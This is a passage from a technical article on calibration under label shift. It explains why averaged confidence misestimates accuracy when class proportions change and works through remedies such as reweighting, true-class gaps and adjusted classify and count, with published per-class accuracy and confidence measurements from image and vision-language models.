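A class with a probability of 0.40 occurs 50% of the time in the top row and 30% in the bottom row, so 40% overall. The frequencies for 0.35 and 0.10 also average to those values, and the remaining probabilities match their frequencies exactly. Every class probability is therefore calibrated. But averaged confidence is 0.483 and accuracy is 0.517, because the average uses only the highest probability in each row.

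Full-vector calibration implies the three weaker forms, since each of them only pools examples with different vectors, but the weaker forms don't imply full-vector calibration. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, construct a three-class model that outputs six vectors equally often. When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true class frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), and when it outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Both vectors predict class 2 with confidence 0.6, and class 2 occurs 60% of the time across the two. The model meets all three weaker conditions even though all six of its vectors are wrong.

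Full-vector calibration is also hard to verify, because this takes enough labelled examples near every probability vector that the model outputs. If the entries are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible vectors with two classes, 66 with three, 1,001 with five and 92,378 with ten. Gupta and Ramdas consider full-vector calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

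All four of these conditions group examples by the model's output. Label shift changes the share of each true class within such a group, so a predicted probability that matched the observed frequency on the source may not match it on the target. The true-class gap instead groups examples by their true class, and label shift doesn't change the distribution of examples within those groups. In the A/B example, the only condition that fails is that the true-class gap be zero for each class. The gaps are $-0.014$ and $+0.125$.

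| Condition | Holds on the source in the A/B example | Guarantees a correct average on the source | Guarantees it at every mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class-wise calibration | Yes | Only with two classes | No |
| Calibration within each predicted class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full-vector calibration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero true-class gaps | No | Yes | Yes |

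A zero gap is a weak requirement in that it constrains only one average per class, so a developer with enough labels can check it with $K$ subtractions. It does not establish that predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, as the earlier X-ray classifier with confidences of 0.76 and 0.96 showed.

### Why calibration cannot hold at two mixes

One might hope for a better-trained model whose probabilities stay calibrated when the mix changes. With two classes, no such model exists unless it is perfect. Let $s$ be the model's probability for class B, and let $h_A(s)$ and $h_B(s)$ be the shares of the members of A and of B that receive the score $s$. On the source, the odds of B among examples with score $s$ are

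$$\frac{P(B \mid s)}{P(A \mid s)} = \frac{p_B}{p_A} \cdot \frac{h_B(s)}{h_A(s)}.$$

Label shift leaves $h_A$ and $h_B$ as they are and replaces $p_B/p_A$ with $q_B/q_A$. It therefore multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor,

$$\lambda = \frac{q_B / q_A}{p_B / p_A}.$$

If the score is calibrated on the source, the odds there are $s/(1-s)$. If it is also calibrated on the target, the odds there are $s/(1-s)$ too, which requires

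$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \lambda\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Since the class mix has changed, $\lambda$ isn't 1, and the equation can hold only if the odds are zero or infinite, so only scores of 0 and 1 stay calibrated.

When B grows from 10% to 50% in the example, $\lambda$ is 9, but the model still outputs the old probabilities.

With more than two classes, an uncertain probability vector stays calibrated if all the classes to which it gives any probability have grown or shrunk by the same factor. For example, if two breeds of dog both become twice as common, a prediction that splits all its probability between them stays calibrated. If every class has changed by a different factor, the model must again be certain to stay calibrated.

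Research on fairness reached the same result. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) discuss a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of another arrest. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same mean score in both groups for positive cases, and the same mean score in both groups for negative cases. They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

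To apply this to label shift, treat the source and the target as the two groups and the share of B as the base rate. A fixed model satisfies both requirements on mean scores automatically, because the scores within each class keep their distribution. Calibration must then fail on the source or on the target. (Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people with the same features have the same risk in either group, which isn't so under label shift. But they point out that the features may include the group itself, so the assumption costs no generality.)

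Means alone are enough for a proof. If the mean score equals the share of B, then

$$q_B\, m_B + (1 - q_B)\, m_A = q_B,$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores of the two classes. This equation has only one solution for $q_B$, unless $m_B = 1$ and $m_A = 0$. In the example the means are 0.071 for A and 0.361 for B, and the solution is 10%, the source share. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, by which a model can stay nearly calibrated only if the shift is small or the model is nearly perfect.

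The impossibility does not always apply to confidence calibration, because confidence calibration pools the two labels. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of two mirrored clouds of points, the model is right equally often on both classes at every level of confidence. Its confidence is therefore calibrated at every class mix, although its class probabilities are calibrated only at 50/50.

### Reweighting the probabilities

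Since fixed probabilities can't suit every mix, one remedy is to change them along with the mix. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ on the target is

$$P_{\text{tgt}}(k \mid x) = \frac{q_k\, P(x \mid k)}{P_{\text{tgt}}(x)}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(x \mid k) = \frac{P_{\text{src}}(k \mid x)\, P_{\text{src}}(x)}{p_k}.$$

Substituting the second expression into the first gives $P_{\text{src}}(k \mid x)$ times $q_k/p_k$, times a factor that is the same for every class. That factor drops out once the probabilities add up to one, which leaves the reweighted probability

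$$f'_k = \frac{(q_k/p_k)\, f_k}{\sum_j (q_j/p_j)\, f_j}.$$

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to update a classifier's predictions as class proportions drift, for example when flu season starts.

The derivation assumes that the model's output equals the true probability for each input, but full-vector calibration on the source is enough. Within each class, label shift changes neither the distribution of the inputs nor that of the vector $f$, so the same steps work with $f$ in place of $x$.

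Calibrated confidence isn't enough, because the formula also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two outputs for an image, both with a confidence of 0.9 in "no creature". The first gives the remaining 0.1 to "person", and the second gives it to "animal". If people become five times as common relative to the other two classes, the probability of "no creature" falls to 0.64 in the first output and stays at 0.9 in the second.

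Class-wise calibration can also leave individual confidences wrong after reweighting. In their three-class example, the vector (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) belongs to a group of inputs that never contains class 1, so the group's true class frequencies stay at (0, 0.7, 0.3) however common class 1 becomes. If class 1 triples relative to the other two, reweighting nevertheless changes the vector to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). These errors happen to cancel when averaged over all six vectors, and the accuracy estimate is still correct at 0.60. Full-vector calibration therefore guarantees a correct estimate but isn't necessary for one.

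The formula also needs the target proportions $q_k$, which a developer usually has to estimate from unlabelled data. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a maximum-likelihood estimate based on the model's probabilities converges to the true proportions if the model has full-vector calibration on the source and its outputs distinguish the classes sufficiently. It also shows that class-wise calibration isn't enough. In its two-class illustration, the estimate's error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the calibration error, so poor calibration does more harm when the shift is large and the correction matters more.

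Podkopaev and Ramdas test reweighting on their two simulated clouds. The second class grows from 50% of the source to 80% of the target, so reweighting multiplies its odds by 4 and turns a probability of 0.5 into the correct 0.8. They also fit a linear classifier, sort its scores into bins, and replace each score with the second class's frequency among the source points in that bin. These frequencies are far from the true ones on the target, but reweighting brings them close, and using estimated class proportions instead of the true ones makes almost no difference. The result confirms the formula, but the simulation satisfies label shift by construction, so it can't show how often real data does.

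#### Which probability to average

To estimate the accuracy of the classifier in use, one averages the reweighted probability of the label that it originally gave:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{tgt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f'_{\hat{y}_i}(x_i).$$

At 50/50 in the A/B example, the weights are $0.5/0.9 = 0.556$ for A and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for B. The probability of A after a reading of "A" falls from 0.955 to 0.704, and the probability of B after a reading of "B" rises from 0.571 to 0.923. These are the precisions of the two labels on the target. The estimate is

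$$0.675 \times 0.704 + 0.325 \times 0.923 = 0.775,$$

which is the true accuracy.

When B makes up 90% of the target, it becomes important not to take the highest reweighted probability instead.

| | 10% B (source) | 50% B | 90% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples with reading "A" | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.455 |
| Probability of A after reading "A" | 0.955 | 0.704 | 0.209 |
| Probability of B after reading "B" | 0.571 | 0.923 | 0.991 |
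| Average for the original label | 0.915 | 0.775 | 0.635 |
| Average of the new maximum | 0.915 | 0.775 | 0.900 |

When B makes up 90% of the target, an example with reading "A" belongs to B with probability 0.791. The classifier in use, which still labels it A, has an accuracy of 0.635. The average of the new maximum, 0.900, is the accuracy of a different classifier, which picks the most probable class after reweighting and so labels everything B. Wu and colleagues want that adapted classifier, but as an estimate of the old classifier's accuracy, this average is more than 26 points too high. In this example, the two averages differ once B exceeds about 70% of the target.

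#### How reweighting magnifies errors

Reweighting can turn small errors in the source probabilities into large ones. Suppose the probability of B after a reading of "A" were 0.055 instead of 0.045. At 50/50, the reweighted probability would be 0.342 instead of 0.296, so an error of one percentage point would grow to nearly five.

Podkopaev and Ramdas bound this effect using the sum of the absolute errors in a bin over all classes. They define $\kappa$ as the largest ratio $q_k/p_k$ divided by the smallest nonzero ratio. The total error on the target is at most $2\kappa$ times the total error on the source, plus a term for errors in the estimated ratios. The value of $\kappa$ is 9 for the move to 50/50 and 81 for the move to 90% B.

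The bound is pessimistic. Another of their results shows that, with 90% probability, 1,000 labelled source examples in each of ten bins keep the total error in every bin below 0.11. Multiplying 0.11 by $2 \times 9$ gives a bound of 1.98, just under the maximum possible total error of 2. So at this level of shift the bound guarantees almost nothing even with 10,000 labels, although reweighting may work much better in practice.

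### Scores fitted to the true classes

Another remedy makes the true-class gaps zero directly rather than through the probabilities. The true classes of the target examples are unknown, so a correction can't subtract $g_k$ from the confidence of every member of class $k$ and can use only the model's output. The simplest correction gives every example with predicted label $j$ the same score $u_j$, regardless of its confidence.

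Let $M_{kj}$ be the share of true members of class $k$ that the model labels $j$. This is the contingency table with each row divided by its total, and its diagonal holds the class accuracies. The mean score on members of class $k$ is a weighted average of the $u_j$, so the gaps are zero if

$$\sum_j M_{kj}\, u_j = a_k \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

That is $K$ linear equations with $K$ unknowns. In the A/B example they are

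$$0.95\, u_A + 0.05\, u_B = 0.95, \qquad 0.40\, u_A + 0.60\, u_B = 0.60,$$

and the solution is $u_A = 0.982$ and $u_B = 0.345$. The average score is now right at every mix. It is $0.895 \times 0.982 + 0.105 \times 0.345 = 0.915$ on the source, $0.675 \times 0.982 + 0.325 \times 0.345 = 0.775$ at 50/50, and 0.635 when B makes up 90%.

These scores are wrong as probabilities on the source. Predictions of B are right 57% of the time there but have a score of 0.345, while predictions of A are right 95.5% of the time but have a score of 0.982. A developer who checked calibration separately for each label would reject these scores in favour of the original confidences, which pass the check but fail after the shift. The scores match the precision of both labels in a population where B makes up 4.2%, and the earlier proof shows that they can't do so in any other.

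The scores needn't lie between 0 and 1. If the model's accuracy on B were 0.40 instead of 0.60, the solution would be 1.03 for the label A and $-0.54$ for the label B. Neither score could be a probability of being correct, but the average score across examples would still equal accuracy.

#### The same answer from estimated proportions

Averaging these scores is the same as estimating the class proportions first. Let $t_j$ be the share of target examples that the model labels $j$. Under label shift, in a large sample,

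$$t_j = \sum_k q_k M_{kj}.$$

One can solve these equations for the $q_k$ and then compute $\sum_k q_k a_k$. In matrix form, the estimated proportions are $\hat{q} = (M^{\top})^{-1} t$, so

$$\hat{q}^{\top} a = t^{\top} M^{-1} a = t^{\top} u,$$

and the right-hand side is the average score. At 50/50, for instance, the model labels 67.5% of the examples A. Solving $0.95\, q_A + 0.40\,(1 - q_A) = 0.675$ gives $q_A = 0.5$, and $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$.

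This is an old way of estimating proportions, called adjusted classify and count. For two classes, Tasche proves that under label shift it recovers the exact proportions from a whole population, as long as the prediction isn't independent of the true class. Wu and colleagues apply the same inverse to one prediction at a time. In the example, a single prediction of A gives an estimate of 109% A and $-9\%$ B. These values can't be probabilities for one example, but such estimates are correct on average. The corresponding accuracy is $1.09 \times 0.95 - 0.09 \times 0.60 = 0.982$, which is the score $u_A$ again.

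Accuracy and class proportions are also linked without label shift. Moreo proves that, for two classes, a perfect method for any one of three problems would also solve the other two: calibrating on unlabelled data, estimating class proportions and predicting accuracy. But his proofs apply the perfect method separately to parts of the target, such as all the examples with the same score. Label shift makes the task much easier, because one set of overall proportions is enough once the class accuracies are known from the source. Moreo also describes LEAP, which solves linear equations for every cell of the target's contingency table and so can estimate precision and other measures besides accuracy.

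The contingency table also makes full-vector calibration easier to obtain. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a model has full-vector calibration if it outputs the true class frequencies given any function of the input. Since the predicted label is such a function, one can replace the model's probabilities with the source frequencies of each true class among examples with the same predicted label, and reweight those. With exact proportions, this again gives $\sum_k q_k a_k$, without assuming anything about the model's calibration. However, all examples with the same predicted label then get the same probabilities, which discards information about how they differ. Garg, Wu and colleagues attribute the lower precision of proportions estimated from a contingency table to this loss of information.

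### Weak classifiers and rare classes

The linear equations have no unique solution if the rows of $M$ are linearly dependent, for example if the model assigns labels in the same proportions to the members of two classes. When the rows are nearly dependent, small errors become large. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that the estimate of the proportions is unbiased but warns that inverting the matrix "might amplify slight errors".

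With two classes, the effect on accuracy is easy to work out. An error in the share of examples labelled A changes the estimated accuracy by

$$u_A - u_B = \frac{a_A - a_B}{a_A + a_B - 1}$$

times as much. In the example this factor is $0.35/0.55 = 0.64$, so the error shrinks. If the model were right on only 70% of A and 35% of B, the factor would be $0.35/0.05 = 7$. With 1,000 target examples at 50/50, chance alone gives the share labelled A a standard error of about 1.5 points, which becomes about 10 points of accuracy. If the two class accuracies were equal, the factor would be zero, because accuracy would then be the same at every mix and the proportions wouldn't matter.

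Maximum-likelihood estimates of the proportions have a similar weakness. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* bounds their error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of target examples. The second is proportional to the calibration error, so more target data doesn't reduce it. Both are divided by a number that approaches zero as the model's outputs for different classes become harder to tell apart.

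Scarce labels can be an even bigger problem, and no amount of unlabelled target data solves it. In a source of 200 examples with 10% B, there are only 20 members of B from which to estimate the model's accuracy on that class. If the true value is 0.6, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11.$$

The model would label 12 of the 20 correctly on average, but 10 or 14 would not be unusual. Suppose everything else is known exactly and the target is split 50/50.

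| Members of B labelled correctly | Estimated $a_B$ | Estimated share of B | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.675 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.775 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 42% | 0.844 |

The errors compound because underestimating the accuracy on B also makes the estimated share of B too high, and both mistakes lower the estimate. With the 20 examples, the estimate has a total standard error of about 9 points, whereas plain averaged confidence is off by less than 6 points on the same target. The unbiased correction can therefore easily be further from the truth than the biased average it replaces. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 400 labelled members of B, or some 4,000 source examples drawn at random.

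Reweighting still requires these labels. About 179 of the 200 source examples have the reading "A", and the frequency of B among them has a standard error of 1.5 points. At 50/50, reweighting magnifies that error nearly fivefold, so the reweighted probability has a standard error of more than 7 points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas encounter the same drawback in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If they set the inclusion threshold separately for each true class, the guarantee holds within every class and therefore for every mix of classes, so they don't need to estimate the class proportions. But this splits the labelled data into $K$ parts, and the sets grow larger when the classes overlap.

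When labels are too scarce for a usable estimate, the class accuracies still limit how far accuracy can move. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that a classifier's lowest possible accuracy under label shift is its accuracy on its worst class, reached when the target contains only that class. In the A/B example, accuracy must lie between 0.60 and 0.95 whatever the mix. But the lower limit is the rare class's accuracy, so with 20 labels it has the same standard error of 0.11.

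## Measurements of accuracy and confidence by class in trained models

To find a model's true-class gaps, a developer needs its accuracy and mean confidence on the members of each class. Published measurements often include only one of these, or give confidence only for all classes combined.

### Imbalanced training data

In *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) grouped examples by true class and reported that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability of the minority class for examples that belong to it.

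A well-calibrated model can show the same pattern. In the A/B example, members of B get a mean probability of 0.361 for B, and members of A get 0.929 for A. The total probability given to the wrong class is the same for both classes, but B has a ninth as many members. This kind of underestimation can also produce a positive true-class gap, as it does for B.

Neural networks trained on long-tailed data, where a few classes have many examples and most have few, are also overconfident overall. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, thinned out the training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and kept the test set balanced. At the most extreme setting the commonest class had 500 training images and the rarest had 5. These are the results for their starting model, before they applied any of their remedies:

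| Commonest class to rarest | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 58.5% | 27.5% | 86.0% |
| 50 to 1 | 46.0% | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| 100 to 1 | 41.2% | 36.3% | 77.5% |

The last column is calculated, and equals the mean confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Accuracy fell by 17 points between the mildest and the most severe imbalance, while mean confidence, on that assumption, fell by less than 9. But the more imbalanced training sets also have fewer images, and their class mix is further from that of the balanced test set, so label shift probably accounts for some of the calibration error.

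Zhong and colleagues also give accuracy by true class for a long-tailed version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, then retrained its last layer on balanced samples to help the rare classes. It still correctly classified only 29.5% of test images from classes with fewer than 20 training images, compared with 62.5% of those from classes with more than 100. The deeper ResNet-152 had a similar gap, scoring 30.6% and 64.9%.

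They conclude that networks are more overconfident on common classes than on rare ones, and support this with a plot of predicted probabilities for common, medium and rare classes. But they don't specify whether they grouped the images by true or predicted class. If they grouped them by predicted class, the plot is consistent with the overconfident majority predictions and underconfident minority predictions that Li and colleagues describe. If they grouped them by true class, high confidence on the common classes doesn't mean that the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest there, because accuracy on those classes is also much higher.

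### Why models do worse on rare classes

One cause is a decision boundary that favours common classes. If A makes up 90% of the training data, an input equally typical of A and B belongs to A with probability 0.9, so a well-trained model labels it A. The model labels an input B only if it is at least nine times as typical of B as of A. This maximises overall accuracy on the training mix, but most of the resulting errors fall on members of B. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) measures this with the false head rate, the share of true members of rare classes that the model assigns to common ones. In the A/B example, the false head rate is 40%, while only 5% of the members of A are labelled B.

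The network's last layer can exaggerate the preference for common classes. It computes the logit of class $k$ by multiplying the image's features by weights $w_k$ and adding up the results. During training, the loss on images of class $k$ keeps falling as their logit for $k$ rises, however high it gets. Training pushes up the weights of a class with 1,280 images far more often than those of a class with 5, so the common class ends up with larger weights overall, which produce larger logits. Borderline images then get the common label, often with a probability near 1. Zhong and colleagues explain overconfidence on common classes this way.

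Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Classes Are Not Equal* that, in a ResNet-50 trained on long-tailed ImageNet, the size of a class's weights rose with both its frequency and its accuracy. When they retrained the last layer on balanced samples, the weights became more even and accuracy on rare classes improved.

Overfitting is another likely cause. A network trained on only five pictures of a class may learn their backgrounds instead of the object, and then fail to recognise the object elsewhere. Repeating the pictures to balance the data can make this worse, because each of the five has to appear 100 times to match a class with 500 images. Zhong and colleagues warn that this practice can cause heavy overfitting, especially on small data sets.

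High confidence on classes that are rare in the training data is weak evidence of accuracy. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a detector for 31 classes of British wildlife. Its mean confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 on every class, including 0.969 on the 274 examples of curlew chicks. However, its developers measured this on the full data set, including the training images, and they caution that such a detector "can be confidently wrong". Calculating the true-class gap for curlew chicks would also require the detector's accuracy on new photographs of them.

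### What resampling and reweighting do to probabilities

Practitioners often balance imbalanced training data by discarding majority-class examples, repeating minority-class examples or giving them more weight in the loss. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) points out that discarding majority examples biases the predictions, because the model is trained on a different distribution from the one it will be used on. *Unbalanced Classes*, from the documentation for an R package, says balancing is typically unnecessary and possibly harmful for much the same reason.

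To see the size of the effect in the A/B example, suppose the developer keeps only one in nine members of A, so that both classes have equal shares, and the model learns the exact probabilities for this balanced set.

| | Trained on 90% A, 10% B | Trained on 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B after reading "A" | 0.045 | 0.296 |
| Probability of B after reading "B" | 0.571 | 0.923 |
| True-class gap of A | −0.014 | −0.235 |
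| True-class gap of B | +0.125 | +0.235 |
| Bias when B makes up 10% | 0 | −18.8 points |
| Bias when B makes up 50% | +5.6 points | 0 |

Balancing raises the probability of B at both readings, which corrects the underestimation that Wallace and Dahabreh describe. But it widens both gaps and only changes the mix at which they cancel. On the original population, where 10% of examples are B, averaged confidence is now nearly 19 points too low, and the mean probability of B is 36%. Counting each member of B nine times in the loss would have the same effect here, because the balanced mix's probabilities minimise the weighted loss.

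Results for trained networks partly agree with this account. On long-tailed ImageNet, Zhong and colleagues report a calibration error of 13.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The error drops to 9.0% when they retrain the last layer on balanced samples and to 4.9% when they only rescale that layer's weights for each class. Since the test set is balanced, balanced retraining should bring the predicted probabilities closer to the test set's class mix. The retrained model could do worse on data with the original long-tailed mix.

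Even with a reweighted loss, training still pushes the logits ever larger. On CIFAR-100 with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, Zhong and colleagues found a calibration error of 20.2% with class-balanced weighting. Their own method, label-aware smoothing, lowers the target probability for the correct class to 0.6 for the most common class and 0.9 for the rarest. Together with two other changes to training, this reduced the error to 4.8%.

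That is a large improvement in overall calibration, but it may not have made the true-class gaps more equal. Zhong and colleagues observe that smoothing lowered confidence on common classes and slightly raised it on rare ones. If their plot groups images by true class, confidence fell on the classes with the highest accuracy and rose on those with the lowest. The gaps could then have become less equal even though the overall calibration error shrank.

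### Hard classes in balanced data

Even when every class has the same number of training images, accuracy varies widely. Cui and colleagues measured it by true class on eight balanced data sets. To compare models, they ranked the classes of each data set by the accuracy of one reference model and divided them into three equal groups. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model and test data | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third | Best class | Worst class |
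|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 100 | 20 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 98 | 57 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.3 | 61.8 | 33.4 | 100 | 0 |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, a different kind of network from the ResNets. CLIP compares images with written class names, and Cui and colleagues tested it without training it on ImageNet. In the first row, the best class is "ostrich" and the worst is "screen".

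Chance exaggerates the extremes somewhat. The ImageNet test has only 50 images per class, so measured accuracy on a class with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. But noise can't explain a class at 16%, and the classes that are hard for the ResNet-50 are also hard for the ViT-B, on average. (Both models saw the same 50 images of each class, so an unusually difficult set would count against both.)

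The spread also appears in later work on a smaller scale. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes before he set some aside. The model correctly classified 97.1% of the automobiles in the test set but only 83.7% of the cats. Its most frequent errors were labelling dogs as cats (67 of 1,000 test images) and cats as dogs (66 of 1,000). He trained only one network, so the exact figures would differ in another run.

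#### Similar classes and wrong labels

These differences in accuracy seem to come from the features that earlier layers extract, since the weights of the last layer don't explain them. Cui and colleagues trained on balanced ImageNet and found that the last-layer weights of easy and hard classes were about equally large. The spread in accuracy remained when they replaced the last layer with a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, and also when they fixed the layer so that every pair of classes was equally far apart.

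These features vary more within hard classes because the objects appear in more varied scenes and overlap with other classes. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* (2024) gives the example of "velvet". Velvet is used for bags and for people's and pets' clothes, so a picture of it usually contains something else that the network could identify.

Cui and colleagues also derive a constraint that links confusion between classes to low accuracy. Once training has converged, the probabilities the model gives class $k$ across the training set must sum to the number of training images of class $k$. If a class has 1,000 images and the model gives it a total probability of 300 on other classes' images, its own images can account for only 700, an average of 0.70 each. For a class with 5,000 images, the same 300 would leave an average of 0.94. A common class can therefore receive many false predictions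 and still have high accuracy, while a hard class in balanced data can't. The equation alone doesn't establish that false predictions cause the low accuracy, since similar images from different classes would produce both.

Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. A photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a monitor, but ImageNet gives it only one label. On a relabelled version that allows several labels per image, the accuracy of the worst class rises from 16% to 45%. If this is the same class on the same images, its true-class gap shrinks by 29 points, because relabelling doesn't change the model's confidence. So a class may look overconfident because of errors in its labels, not in the model's probabilities.

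Better training narrows the accuracy gap between classes but doesn't remove it. Pretraining a ViT-B to fill in hidden parts of images raised accuracy by 4.1 points on the hardest third of ImageNet classes and 1.1 points on the easiest third. Reweighting the loss towards hard classes also raised their accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on the other classes and didn't improve overall accuracy.

### Whether confidence follows accuracy

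If confidence on hard classes were as low as accuracy, averaged confidence would remain correct when those classes became more common. Cui and colleagues don't report mean confidence by class, but they treat the mean probability that a well-calibrated model assigns to a class for its own members as an indicator of accuracy on that class. This doesn't work in the A/B example, where the mean probability is 0.361 for B but accuracy is 0.60.

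Gogulapati's overall figures permit a rough calculation for cats. On a separate set of 1,000 images, his network had a mean confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.924. Even if its confidence was 1 on every correct answer, the wrong answers must have had a mean confidence of at least

$$\frac{0.981 - 0.924}{0.076} = 0.75.$$

Mean confidence is therefore at most 0.25 higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. If these two means are the same for every class, as in the earlier formula for $c_k$, the 13.4-point difference in accuracy between automobiles and cats corresponds to a difference in mean confidence of at most 3.4 points.

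If cats grow from 10% to 50% of the data while the other nine classes shrink in proportion, accuracy calculated from the test results falls from 92.9% to 88.8%. Confidence falls by at most 1.0 point, so the estimate becomes 3 to 4 points worse. This result assumes equal means. Without that assumption, an overall confidence of 0.981 across ten equally common classes allows the mean confidence on cats to be anywhere from 0.81 to 1, so only measuring confidence by class would show how much worse the estimate becomes.

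In many networks, confidence varies little between images. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that a ResNet-56 gave half of all CIFAR-10 images a confidence above 0.99999. As a model's confidence on every image approaches 1, each true-class gap approaches the error rate on that class. In the limit, averaged confidence stays at 1 when the class mix changes, so the whole change in accuracy becomes bias.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images, comes close to this limit. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested it on 2,000 questions from the VQAv2 collection and found a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6%. The paper doesn't break these results down by class, but with a mean this high, confidence can't differ much between large classes. If each distinct answer counts as a class, any class that makes up a tenth of the questions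 must have a mean confidence of at least about 0.99. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is therefore almost equal to its error rate. If a fifth of the questions moved from answers on which the model is 80% accurate to answers on which it is 40% accurate, accuracy would fall by 8 points and averaged confidence would hardly change.

Other vision-language models are underconfident, or are overconfident on one data set and underconfident on another. The same researchers found that the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was right 92.2% of the time on a second data set, COCO, with confidence mostly between 0.37 and 0.63. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that PLIP, a model for images of stained tissue, had a mean confidence of 74% on each of two collections, but an accuracy of 57.8% on one and 80.5% on the other. These comparisons don't give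 true-class gaps because the data sets have different classes, but they show that confidence can stay the same while accuracy differs by more than 20 points.

Asking a model how sure it is, instead of reading its probabilities, has a similar problem. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) finds that vision-language models systematically overstate their confidence.

Training on some classes can also affect confidence on others. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines CLIP models after prompt tuning, which adjusts the text that represents each class instead of the whole network. The tuned models were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. A developer with labels only for the tuned classes would find confidence below accuracy and could wrongly expect the same for new classes.

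### Calibration errors by class

Several measures have "class" in their names but don't measure class accuracy or the true-class gap. *Beyond ECE* (2026) discusses a version of per-class accuracy defined as the share of all images in the data set for which the model is right about whether the image belongs to class $k$. With $K$ classes and overall accuracy $A$, the average of this measure over the classes is $(K - 2 + 2A)/K$. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that is 99.96%. A class with only 16% of its images classified correctly barely affects the measure, because its 42 missed images are fewer than one in a thousand of all the images. Class accuracy in the sense of recall doesn't have this problem, because it is computed only over the class's own images.

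The class-wise expected calibration error, which *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) describes, measures how far a model is from class-wise calibration. Some other papers instead compute an ordinary calibration error separately for the members of each class or group of classes. In the A/B example, both measures differ from the true-class gap:

| Measure on the source | Class A | Class B |
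|---|---|---|
| Class-wise calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error among true members | 0.071 | 0.639 |
| True-class gap | −0.014 | +0.125 |

The error among true members of B is large even though the model is fully calibrated. The model misclassifies every member with confidence 0.955 and correctly classifies every member with confidence 0.571, so it is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. These differences mostly cancel in the true-class gap.

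Calibration error has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) gives each class a signed score and finds that many more classes are underconfident than overconfident in standard vision transformers, but this count doesn't determine the bias in averaged confidence.

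Accuracy and calibration error together can still limit the gap. Let $O$ be the overconfident part of the error and $U$ the underconfident part, so that the calibration error is $O + U$ and the gap is $O - U$. Because confidence can't exceed 1, $O$ can't exceed the error rate, $1 - a$. Therefore

$$-(O + U) \;\le\; g \;\le\; 2(1 - a) - (O + U),$$

and $g$ also can't exceed $O + U$. *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior* (2025) publishes both figures for common, medium and rare classes of handwritten digits. The last column below is arithmetic for TLC, one of the methods it compares, and assumes that the groups consist of true members, as is usual in research on long-tailed data.

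| Classes | Accuracy | Calibration error | Possible true-class gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98.0% | 38.1% | −38.1 to −34.1 |
| Medium | 85.0% | 26.7% | −26.7 to +3.3 |
| Rare | 76.5% | 22.6% | −22.6 to +22.6 |

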